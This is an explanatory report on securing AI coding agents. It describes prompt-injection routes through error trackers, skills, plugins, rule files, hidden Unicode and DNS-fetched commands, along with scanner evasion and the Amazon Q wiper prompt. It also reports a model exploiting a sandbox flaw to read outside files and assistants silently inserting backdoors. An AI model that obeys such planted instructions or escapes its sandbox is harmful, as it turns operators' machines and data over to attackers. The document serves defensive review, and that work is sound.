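In their 2025 tests, Liu and colleagues grouped attacks by purpose. With Cursor in automatic mode, attacks that explored the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 68.2% for attacks that sought passwords and other credentials and 62.7% for attacks that tried to keep access to the machine for later. These actions use ordinary developer tools and permissions, so an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the operating system.

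A sandbox lowers the potential damage from every source, including sources the operator has forgotten about, so it can reduce the attack surface more than removing any single source would. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent still needs enough access to do its job. In the earlier example, the test output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key in the project's source code. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project would allow this.

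Code the agent writes can also do harm outside the sandbox. Liu and colleagues rewrote their 314 attacks so that the agent would put the malicious command into the project's source code. In one Python project, 277 of the resulting files (88.2%) contained the malicious code. If a developer later runs the program outside the sandbox, that code runs with the developer's full rights. Blocking the agent from using the terminal wouldn't prevent this.

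Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Who can write, and who checks

Far more people can often write to an agent's context than the operator expects. If an agent summarises a public Slack channel, anyone who can post there can write to its context. Liu and colleagues (2026) collect flaws that researchers found in coding assistants. In Windsurf, a file name could carry an instruction because the harness added file names to the prompt. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to run commands without approval.

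Publishing a skill is almost as easy. According to Liu and colleagues, it takes a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The skill doesn't need a cryptographic signature, and nobody reviews its security before it is published.

Popularity is a poor substitute for review. The rule files in the 2025 experiment came from a collection with more than 33,000 stars on GitHub, but a star shows only that somebody liked the collection, possibly in an earlier version. Accepting a prompt to trust a project is also weak evidence of review, because a developer can do so without opening a file. One Claude Code flaw let a poisoned configuration file run code before the prompt appeared. Pinning a plugin to a version that someone has checked is better, provided the harness loads that version.

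Most authors are probably honest, but that doesn't protect an operator who uses many authors' work. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from the largest public registries. An operator who installs 10 skills at random from a collection with that rate has about a 76% chance of getting at least one with a critical problem. Careful choice should lower that chance, and not all critical problems are deliberate.

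Attackers seek out open channels that let them write to many agents with little effort, so the share of dishonest authors in such a channel can rise as more agents read it. Honest authors can also pass on an attack without knowing it, for instance by copying a stranger's text or losing control of an account.

The vendor has presumably checked its system prompt, but on its own behalf. Outsiders would find the prompt hard to tamper with, so it adds little to the attack surface, but any text they did manage to insert would reach every customer.

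### Agentjacking through an error tracker

A case from June 2026 combines the four premises outside the laboratory. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes research by Tenet Security, which specialises in securing AI agents. The research concerns Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software so that developers can fix the errors.

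A website that uses Sentry contains an identifier called a DSN, which lets visitors' browsers send error reports. The DSN is public by design. It allows people to submit reports but not read them, and Sentry tells customers it is safe to include in a web page. An attacker can copy it and submit a false report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the false report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the recommended command with the developer's privileges.

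Tenet confirmed that the attack worked against more than 100 real targets. It reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the planted command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations with DSNs that would accept false reports, though some of them may never connect an agent to Sentry.

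Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the mechanism is easy to follow and doesn't depend on the exact success rate. Before agents, a public address for error reports was a small risk because a developer would read a report before acting on it. Connecting an agent turned the same address into a route to the developer's shell. Sentry itself didn't have to change, so a security review of Sentry from the year before could have been correct at the time and still have missed the danger.

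The 85% success rate in June is far higher than the rates below 1% in July's system card. The tests used different models, products and attacks, which could account for much of the gap. It probably also mattered that the developer had asked the agent to act on the error reports, so following advice in one of them looked like part of the job. A planted instruction is harder to notice when it fits the task, and an attacker who plants one in an error tracker already knows what the task will be.

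### Adding up the sources

A simple calculation shows how small risks accumulate. Suppose each source carries an attack in 0.1% of sessions, and 1% of attacks succeed. The chance that a given source causes a compromise in a given session is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. For *n* sources over 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(1,000 × *n*)

This comes to about 3% with 3 sources and about 33% with 40. A developer who starts four sessions a day would reach 1,000 sessions in 250 working days, or about a year.

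The result depends heavily on how often attacks succeed, so the next table changes only that rate. The lowest rate matches Fable 5.1's result for one attempt from the fixed set of attacks, and the highest matches its result against the stronger Shade attacker with probes on.

| Attacks that succeed | Chance of compromise with 3 sources | Chance of compromise with 40 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
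| 1% | 3.0% | 33.0% |
| 12.8% | 31.9% | 99.4% |

Better models make each source safer, but they also encourage people to connect more sources, which can outweigh the gain. If the success rate of attacks through each source falls from 1% to 0.1% and an operator responds by going from 3 sources to 40, the total risk rises slightly, from 3.0% to 3.9%.

Some sources are riskier than others, although the calculation treats them as equal. Suppose 39 sources each carry an attack in 0.01% of sessions because only a few trusted colleagues can write to them, while a public error tracker carries one in 1% of sessions. The tracker then contributes about two and a half times as much risk as the other 39 combined. An operator with limited time should start with the sources that the most strangers can write to.

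A more serious simplification is that the formula treats attacks as independent. It assumes that an attack in one source or session doesn't change the chance of an attack in another, and that each attack succeeds or fails separately. But real attacks share causes. A poisoned file stays in a project from one session to the next, a compromised software package can affect several sources, and wording that works on the model once will probably work again.

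Suppose the 1% success rate is an average over two possible situations. There is a 2% chance that attackers have found a wording that works half the time, and a 98% chance that nothing they write works. The chance of at least one compromise over 1,000 sessions is then about 1.6% with 3 sources and 2.0% with 40. This difference is much smaller than the earlier one between 3% and 33%, because adding sources doesn't make attackers any more likely to have found the wording.

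But if they have found it, an operator with 3 sources should expect one or two compromised sessions out of the 1,000, and an operator with 40 should expect about 20. Averaged across both situations, the expected number of compromised sessions is the same as under independence, 0.03 for 3 sources and 0.4 for 40. Shared causes lower the chance of having any compromised sessions, but when they do occur, an operator with many sources would have to deal with many at once.

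## What counts as reviewing an instruction

Several steps can look like a review of what strangers write without being one. A developer might install a skill because a well-known project lists it, see that a scanner found nothing wrong, and click "trust" when prompted, even if nobody has read the skill.

A review is an examination of an exact text by someone entitled to approve it, before the agent acts on it. It has to meet four conditions:

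- Entitlement: the reviewer has the right to approve the text on the operator's behalf.
- Exactness: the reviewer sees every character the model will receive.
- Understanding: the reviewer knows what the text could cause the agent, or any other program, to do.
- Sameness: the text the agent later uses is the text the reviewer approved.

Suppose a colleague adds a line to a project's AGENTS.md telling agents to run `make lint`, which checks code style, before they save a change. The project's lead opens the raw file, looks up what `make lint` runs in this project and approves that version, and the harness loads only the approved version. This counts as a review, and it includes the separate file that defines `make lint`. If someone later changes that definition, the approved line will have a different effect, and the lead needs to look again.

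### Reputation, scanners and trust prompts

In June 2026 the security company Air Security used a harmless skill to test the signals people rely on. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill offered to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. Air Security submitted it to a skill repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed it, as did those built into skills.sh, a large skill catalogue. The company then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

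The skill directed the agent to follow setup instructions on a web page that Air Security controlled, rather than including its own. The page at first led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, the company changed the page to instruct agents to download and run a script. The script only emailed the user's address to Air Security, which counted about 26,000 agents this way. The count comes from the company, which was launching a skill marketplace at the time, but the method doesn't depend on the count being accurate.

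Scanners look for signs of known attacks, but a harmful instruction may show none. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) gives the example of a skill whose last step tells the agent to upload a data file to an outside address for validation. The skill needs no code to do this. Whether the upload is theft depends on what the file contains and who runs the address, and a scanner can't determine either from the skill.

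Attackers can also test a skill against the scanners before publishing it. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it got malicious skills past Cisco's scanner, all three scanners in skills.sh, and the detector at ClawHub, another marketplace. Its testers read the scanners' source code and needed less than an hour to devise and build three of their four skills.

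A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Learning by Doing* (2026) cites a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or about 1 in 630. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among the skills it passes, only about 1 in 5,900 would be malicious. But if every attacker revises a skill until it passes, about 1 in 600 would be malicious, which is slightly worse than with no scan because the scanner has removed only harmless skills.

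Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a fault in Claude Code's trust dialog, combined with inconsistently applied settings, let a newly copied project run code outside any sandbox after one keypress. On automated build machines, where nobody is present to press a key, the code ran without a keypress.

### Who can approve a text

The maintainers who accepted Air Security's skill were entitled to decide what their repository listed, but not to approve instructions for an agent at a company they had never dealt with. The right to approve those instructions belongs to the agent's operator, who can exercise it directly or delegate it, for example to a security team. An operator could also rely on a marketplace's reviews, but would need to know what they involve. Li and colleagues warn that a scan alone is not enough to justify presenting a skill as vetted in a catalogue.

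An agent can't approve text for itself either. *Learning by Doing* considers services that write new skills from records of agents' past work. Command output in those records may contain instructions, and the model that writes the skill may keep them. An agent may also report success when a run has failed, or a program may mark a result as verified without authority to do so. So text from a stranger could become part of a skill labelled "verified" even though nobody entitled to approve it has read it.

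Being able to change a text also doesn't make someone entitled to approve it. In July 2025, an attacker exploited a release process that didn't separate the two in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. According to the AWS bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the assistant's build system held an access token with broader rights than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

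The addition contained a prompt that, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), told the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, including stored data, servers and user accounts, and presented this as a cleaning job. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the version was released on 17 July and that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times in total. Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running and changing anything on customers' systems. Amazon replaced the token, withdrew the version and issued a clean one.

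Customers who trusted Amazon had no reason to doubt the update, because it came from Amazon through the usual channel. The token let the attacker write to the source code, and the release process treated everything in the source code as approved, so no one had to approve the prompt before it shipped. It was luck that a syntax error stopped the prompt from working. Requiring someone other than the author to approve each change before release would have been a better safeguard, provided the token couldn't override that requirement.

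### Seeing every character

A reviewer can read a whole file and still miss part of it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that are invisible on screen but that a model can still receive and interpret. Li and colleagues describe research by Pillar Security, which hid instructions this way in the rule files that coding assistants read from a project. The hidden text could make Copilot and Cursor write code with a backdoor, and the assistants didn't mention the backdoor in their replies.

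AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirms a similar weakness in Amazon's own assistant, where invisible control characters could sometimes disguise commands planted in a file. Amazon's fix was to require a person's confirmation before the assistant ran the commands involved. The user then has a chance to stop an attack, but the hidden text in the file is no easier to see.

Comments can have the same effect without unusual characters. Many instruction files use Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists, which allows comments that are hidden when a website displays the formatted page. If a harness passes the raw file to the model, the model also receives the comments, so a reviewer who read only the formatted page approved the file without seeing everything the model receives.

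The remedy is to review the raw file in an editor that marks invisible characters. Deleting all such characters automatically would damage Persian spelling and some emoji, which depend on them. A program can instead flag them and let the reviewer decide which to delete.

Reviewers can also focus on the wrong part of a file by studying a skill's long body and skimming its header. Li and colleagues point out that the header matters more, because its description loads in every session.

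The model may also receive less than the reviewer approved. Codex stops adding project instruction files when their total size reaches its limit. A security rule in an omitted file has no effect on the model, even if it passed review. It is therefore safest to review the text the harness assembled.

### Knowing what the text can cause

*Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) found that when a developer told a coding agent to trust a project, that decision alone could let the project's code run on the developer's machine before the developer had typed anything.

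Codex asks the user to review a project's hooks separately before their shell commands can run. But the researchers found that a project's configuration could also define a local MCP server, and Codex would start the server's program as soon as the user opened the trusted project. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the machine looked for programs, so when Claude Code automatically ran Git at startup, the machine ran a substitute stored in the project. Neither method required the model to respond or the user to approve a shell command.

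A developer could have opened every relevant file and still missed the danger, because the line that redirected Git was just a list of folders. To recognize it, a reviewer had to know that Claude Code would call Git at startup and that the machine would search those folders in order. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which criminals used the same kind of social engineering. They posed as recruiters and persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects, and the developers' code editor then ran a task from the project.

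Plain instructions are harder to analyse than settings. Li and colleagues note that no existing tool can reliably work out everything a skill's instructions would lead an agent to do across all possible user requests. No review of an instruction file could therefore meet a standard that required predicting every effect. A more practical standard is that the reviewer can say which actions the text asks for, which programs will run as a result, and where data will go. If the reviewer can't say all three for a line, that line should be removed.

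### Time of check and time of use

A reviewer checks a text before the agent uses it, and the text can change in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it is much older than agents. In a typical case, a program checks that a user may read a file, and the user swaps in another file under the same name before the program opens it. That gap may last a fraction of a second, but an agent may use a skill months after someone reviewed it.

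Li and colleagues explain that approval of a skill applies to its identity, not to a particular version of its content. If the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, changes the skill, the new version keeps the old approval. Plug-ins can have the same weakness. Red Hat (2026) warns that when updates have no fixed version and no content check, a user who reruns the installation gets whatever the repository holds at that moment.

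A content hash can close the gap for a fixed text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. SHA-256, a common choice, has 2^256 possible outputs (about 10^77), and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches the fingerprint of the first. A harness could use it as follows:

1. When the reviewer approves a text, the harness computes its hash and stores the result where neither the text's author nor the agent can change it.
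2. Each time the harness needs the text, it reads the file once and computes the hash of what it has read.
3. If the two hashes match, the harness gives the model the copy it has just checked. If they differ, it stops and asks for a new review.

In step 2, the harness has to read the file once and use that copy both to compute the hash and to load the instructions. If it opened the file a second time to load it, someone could change the file in between, and the model would receive text that hadn't been checked. The harness also has to repeat the check whenever it reloads the text. Claude Code, for example, rereads the project's instruction file after summarizing a long conversation, and the agent may have edited the file by then.

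Codex already uses hashes for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex has skipped any project hook since version 0.129.0 until the user has reviewed its exact definition. If the definition changes, the user has to review it again. But the hash covers only the definition, so if a hook runs a script, someone can rewrite the script without changing the hash.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin is a package that can install skills and MCP servers together. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard, published in August, that lets the same plugin work in several vendors' agents. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it, which means recording the hash of one snapshot of its files. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

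*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Air Security found the same flaw in four widely used agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents used the pin to request a snapshot but never verified that the files they ended up with matched it, which is the check that makes a pin effective. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could supply different files without the victim clicking anything. An affected agent could install those files and still report a clean installation of the pinned version.

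The fix is to check which snapshot actually arrived and stop unless it matches the pin. Anthropic made this change in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

Even if the people who reviewed these plugins were entitled to approve the files, read every character and understood the effects, the agent could still have run something else, because the system didn't enforce the pins. An operator who asked only whether the marketplace pinned its plugins would have been told, truthfully, that it did.

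A matching hash also doesn't show that anyone approved the text. Amazon's bulletin gives the hash of the compromised version 1.84.0 so that customers can recognise it. A customer who checked a download against that hash on release day would have found a match. A valid signature wouldn't have helped either, since the release came from Amazon.

### Text that refers to other text

A hash covers every character in a file, including any web address, but not the page at that address. Li and colleagues observe that a hash of Air Security's skill would have stayed the same throughout the attack, because the company changed only the page. They compare such a skill to a pointer, because a reviewer who approves it learns nothing about the instructions it will later retrieve.

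Many published skills have this weakness. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Air Security of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 (12.5%) referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. Together, those skills had 6.7 million installations. The survey measured exposure, not attacks, and most of the outside pages may never turn malicious. The 12.5% share is about 80 times the 0.16% of skills that the study cited in *Learning by Doing* found to be malicious, although the samples differ. For each exposed skill, the operator depends on whoever controls the outside page to remain honest and secure.

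Software packages create the same problem. In a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, which Li and colleagues also describe, a skill's script asked for a package without naming a version. The package was harmless or didn't yet exist when a reviewer looked at the skill. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it automatically. Specifying an exact version and hash for every package prevents this and takes little effort.

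In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) applied the idea to a whole project. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. Their repository contained no malicious code and had ordinary setup notes. Its software would not run until the user initialised it, which is a common requirement. A developer asked Claude Code to get the project working. The agent installed the software, hit the initialisation error and ran the command recommended in the error message.

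That command started a script that looked up a setting in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, and executed whatever came back. The attackers controlled the DNS entry, which held a command that gave them an interactive shell with the developer's rights. The developer's terminal showed two messages, that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready. The attackers could replace the command in the DNS entry at any time without touching the repository.

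Hall and Engelbrecht stress that every file in the repository looks boring and passes review. That is true when the reviewer is searching for malicious code, but a reviewer who asks what each line could cause should stop at the script, because one line retrieves text from outside and runs it. That line could do anything, which is reason enough to refuse approval even if the outside text is harmless on the day of the review.

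An operator can replace such a reference with a copy of the outside text in the reviewed package, where a hash will cover it. The copy may go out of date, but someone can review the update. The operator can also keep the reference and store a hash of the expected text, so that the harness refuses anything different. If the text has to be current, as with a live price list, neither method will work, and the operator should treat whatever arrives as unreviewed.

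Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts retrieve. This would help only if the harness runs the same copy it showed the user. If the script retrieves the text again when it runs, an attacker can supply a different version from the one the user reviewed.

### What to review first

Nobody can review everything an agent reads. Even the small login fix in Anthropic's example session put about 19,700 tokens in the context. Datadog Security Labs points out that an attacker needs only one hiding place in a project, while a reviewer has to find them all. The point is sound, though Datadog has a product in research preview that detects such attacks as they happen. Datadog Security Labs also provides a search command that lists many of the risky settings, but warns that an empty result doesn't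 prove a project is safe.

Asking for more approvals can make review less effective. Li and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts accept them all without reading, as happened with early versions of Android's permission system. Requiring a new approval for every update to every skill would risk the same result. As a compromise, they suggest that the harness ask again only when a change would alter the skill's behaviour by more than some threshold. That is hard to measure, since they also say that no tool can reliably predict what a skill's instructions will do. The length of an edit is a poor substitute, because adding the word "not" can reverse a security rule.

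The objection is decisive for text that doesn't exist until the agent runs, such as test output, web pages and new error reports. An operator can't review this text in advance, and one who read each piece as it arrived would be doing much of the agent's work. Protection against such text has to come from limits on what the agent can do.

The objection is much weaker for standing text. In the same example session, the project's instruction file, the developer's personal instructions and the skill descriptions came to 2,570 tokens, or less than ten minutes' reading. After the first review, the reviewer needs to read only the changes. The operator can also shorten the review by removing unused skills.

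Skills take longer to review because the reviewer also needs to read their full instructions and scripts. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends treating a skill as software that the project depends on. Before using a third-party skill, a reviewer should read its main file, scripts, the resources it refers to and any outside web addresses, and compare each with the skill's stated purpose. For instance, a skill that formats dates has no obvious reason to contact a server.

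The best order depends on how many strangers can write the text, how often it loads and whether it can run code before any other check applies. For most operators, something like this would be reasonable:

| Order | Text | Why it comes here | When to review it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Project settings that can start programs, such as hooks and MCP server definitions | They may run code before the first prompt | When they, or the files they run, change |
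| 2 | Project instruction files, skill descriptions and saved memory | They load in many sessions, whatever the task | When anyone, including the agent, changes them |
| 3 | Skills and plugins that retrieve instructions or packages from elsewhere | Their effects can change while their own files stay the same | Before each use, unless a hash fixes what they retrieve |
| 4 | Other skills and plugins, including their scripts | They mainly affect the tasks that use them | At every update |
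| 5 | Instructions that only the operator can edit | Few people can tamper with them | After any change the operator can't explain |

Popular skills should be higher on this list, because an attacker gains more from corrupting a skill that many people use. Li and colleagues report that a malicious skill on skills.sh was installed more than 1.7 million times in July 2026. The hosting sites removed it within twelve hours of being notified, but copies remained on other sites and on the machines of people who had installed it, so operators who had installed it still had to find and delete it.

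Reading the settings of an unfamiliar project isn't enough. Datadog says to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open it on a disposable machine with no sensitive passwords or keys, even if a quick review finds nothing wrong.

The table leaves out the vendor's own instructions. These need review too, because a stranger's text can reach users through a vendor's official release, as happened in the Amazon Q incident. An operator can review them only if the vendor makes them visible.

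## What the operator should be able to see, including the vendor's instructions

A vendor's instructions can be visible in one sense and hidden in another. A developer may know that Claude Code has a system prompt and never have read it. A colleague may have read it in an editor that displays two different apostrophes as the same mark. There are four grades of visibility:

- Existence: the operator knows that a source can put text in the context.
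- Text: the operator can read what the source contributes.
- Exact characters: the operator can inspect precisely what goes to the model, including characters that are invisible or look alike.
- Change: the operator receives a notice when the text changes.

An operator who knows that an instruction source exists can ask about it or turn it off, but needs to read the text to judge what it might make the agent do. A content hash matches only if the text is exactly the same, and a reviewer who is notified of a change knows that an old approval no longer applies.

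An operator can have one grade of visibility without another. In Claude Code's release notes for 6 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model is now instructed to retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user when a safeguard stops a subagent. Before, it might have done the work itself. An operator who reads the note learns of the change but not the wording of the instructions. The session transcripts on the developer's machine now record the full system prompt, but the operator has to compare two transcripts to find out what changed.

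Small edits to a vendor's prompt can matter to an operator whose agent runs commands. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, compared Claude Code's prompts from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.67 and found that Anthropic had deleted an instruction to explain what a non-trivial shell command does and why the model is running it. A developer who noticed fewer explanations couldn't have told from the terminal whether the model or its instructions had changed.

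### Recording what leaves the machine

The harness runs on the operator's machine, so the operator can record what it sends. The developer Zechner built claude-trace, which replaces the function Claude Code uses for web requests with one that also saves each request and reply to a file. At the time, Claude Code's own transcripts left out the system prompt and the tool descriptions.

Zechner's second tool, cchistory, downloads every published version of Claude Code and removes the check that stops outdated versions from running. It sends each one the word "hello" and saves the system prompt, tool descriptions and additions to the user's message. A website then shows the differences between any two versions. He had to run each version because the program file contains only prompt templates, which the program fills in as it starts.

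The recordings also revealed requests that never enter the main model's context. Claude Code used a smaller model, Haiku, to check whether a proposed shell command concealed a second command. If Haiku detected one, the harness prompted the user for confirmation. An operator who had reviewed only the main system prompt would have missed instructions that helped determine which commands ran without confirmation.

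A one-word test can't trigger the reminders that the harness inserts later in a session. Where the requests are recorded can also affect the result. Many organisations send Claude Code's traffic through a gateway, a server of their own that passes requests on to the vendor. Anthropic's *llm gateway protocol* confirms that the gateway receives the requests meant for the model. But according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, when requests go to an address other than Anthropic's, Claude Code by default turns off tool search and loads all MCP tool descriptions at the start. The context recorded at a gateway can therefore differ from what a developer without one would send.

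### Text added on the vendor's servers

No recording on the operator's side can capture text the vendor adds after receiving a request. The harness encrypts the request and sends it to the vendor's server, which decrypts it and can insert more text before the model processes it. The inserted text never crosses the operator's network, and the reply may depend on it without containing any of it. An operator who saved every byte in both directions would have the exact text that left the machine, but that may not be what the model received.

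OpenAI's server adds text to Codex requests. Willison (2025) found a sign of similar text when he used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. He asked for the current date without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. When he then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to recite what appeared to be the hidden prompt, which included a setting for how wordy its answers should be. A recitation is weaker evidence than a recording, because a model can misquote or invent its instructions. Willison's test worked because the model couldn't have known the date otherwise. A hidden instruction to favour one software library over another would be much harder to detect.

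### The marker in Claude Code's date line

Claude Code gives the model the date in a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." For about three months in 2026, the punctuation of that line could also carry a message to Anthropic.

The Reddit user LegitMichel777 first exposed this in a post that KOCPC reproduces under the title "Anthropic embedded spyware in Claude Code — and attempted to hide it from you". Thereallo (2026) published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

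The code first looked at `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting that redirects requests to another server. If the setting was empty or named Anthropic's own server, the date line stayed normal. Otherwise the harness checked three things:

1. Was the computer's time zone Shanghai or Urumqi?
2. Did the server's name match an entry on a hidden list of domains?
3. Did the server's name contain a keyword for a Chinese AI lab, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu"?

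A yes to the time-zone question changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The answers about the server's name determined the apostrophe in "Today's":

| Name on the domain list? | Name contains a lab keyword? | Apostrophe used |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The ordinary straight one |
| Yes | No | A curly closing quotation mark (U+2019) |
| No | Yes | A "modifier letter apostrophe" (U+02BC) |
| Yes | Yes | A "modifier letter prime" (U+02B9) |

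Four kinds of apostrophe and two date formats give eight combinations, enough to transmit the three yes-or-no answers. Anthropic had also scrambled the lists so that a plain text search of the program wouldn't find them, but anyone who read the code could unscramble them.

The domain list contained Chinese companies and resellers of access to Claude, but also the bare entry "cn". It therefore matched every server name ending in .cn, including the internal gateway of a foreign company's office in China. The keyword test was also broad, because it would flag a gateway with "deepseek" in its name for any reason.

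An operator who knew about the system prompt and read the date line would still have missed the marker unless they checked the exact characters, because the apostrophes look almost identical in most programming fonts. Operators with their own gateways were best placed to find it because they could record the marked requests, but they had no reason to inspect an apostrophe. A test like Zechner's on an ordinary connection would have shown a normal line. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, also reports that the line stayed unchanged when requests went straight to Anthropic.

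Operators also received no notice of the change. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), LegitMichel777 traced the check to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and the release notes didn't mention it.

The marker sent information about the operator's setup to Anthropic through a channel that operators would expect to carry only instructions. It didn't instruct the model to do anything, and neither discoverer reported that it changed the model's replies. The marker also showed that a harness can detect a gateway and send different text because of it, so anyone who uses a gateway to check what the harness sends may see different text from what it sends without one.

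Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the feature was an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker. He promised that the next day's release would complete the removal. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the rollback on 1 July.

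LegitMichel777 called the covert transmission a fundamental violation of users' trust. Thereallo thought the purpose made sense and said the feature wasn't malicious, but objected to the method. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented data field and mentioned it in the release notes. Thereallo also argued that hiding it made the company's other privacy claims harder to believe. The loss of credibility is the more serious problem for an operator, who has to take the vendor's word for everything that happens on its servers.

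### Fable 5's invisible safeguards

Anthropic disclosed its next hidden measure before anyone discovered it, but did so in a 319-page system card. The card, published for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, announced safeguards against using the model for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were systems for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

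For requests about hacking or biology, a flagged user would see Fable 5 hand over to a less capable model. For frontier development, Anthropic wrote, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively. The card named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction.
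- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of the model's weights, or a small set of extra ones, to change how it behaves.

Steering and fine-tuning don't change the prompt, so even a complete copy of the text that reached the model wouldn't reveal them. To learn of them, the operator would need a notice that the vendor had altered the model.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage at length and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. A Hacker News commenter had also quoted it on release day. These quotations are useful because Anthropic has since replaced the wording in the card, and the card's changelog describes the revision without reproducing the old text.

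The original card disclosed the safeguards, but a user who received a weakened answer had no way to know that the safeguards had affected it. A suspicious operator could find the date-line marker in a recorded request, even though Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but a small overall percentage can still mean frequent interference for the few affected.

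Anthropic gave different reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. In the revised card, the company says it is concerned about helping other developers build powerful systems that may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe the risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, and making them robust takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives.

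Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for rivals, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led a project at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. Making the safeguards visible doesn't address either objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The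 System Card*, considered the restriction legitimate but called the original approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier development now get the same treatment as those about hacking. In the chat apps, the most recent Opus model answers and the user receives a notice. Through the API, the server blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system.

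Claude Code users can now choose to be asked before a flagged message goes to another model, and since 4 November subagents stop when that option is on. The choice affects security because the fallback model can be easier to attack, as Anthropic's September tests showed. An operator who doesn't know which model is answering can't judge that risk.

### Remote feature flags

A vendor can also use feature flags to change an agent without releasing a new version or changing how its servers handle the conversation. A feature flag is a value that the harness fetches from the vendor to turn a feature on or choose between versions of it. Claude Code turns on some features this way, using a service called GrowthBook, according to Anthropic's documentation.

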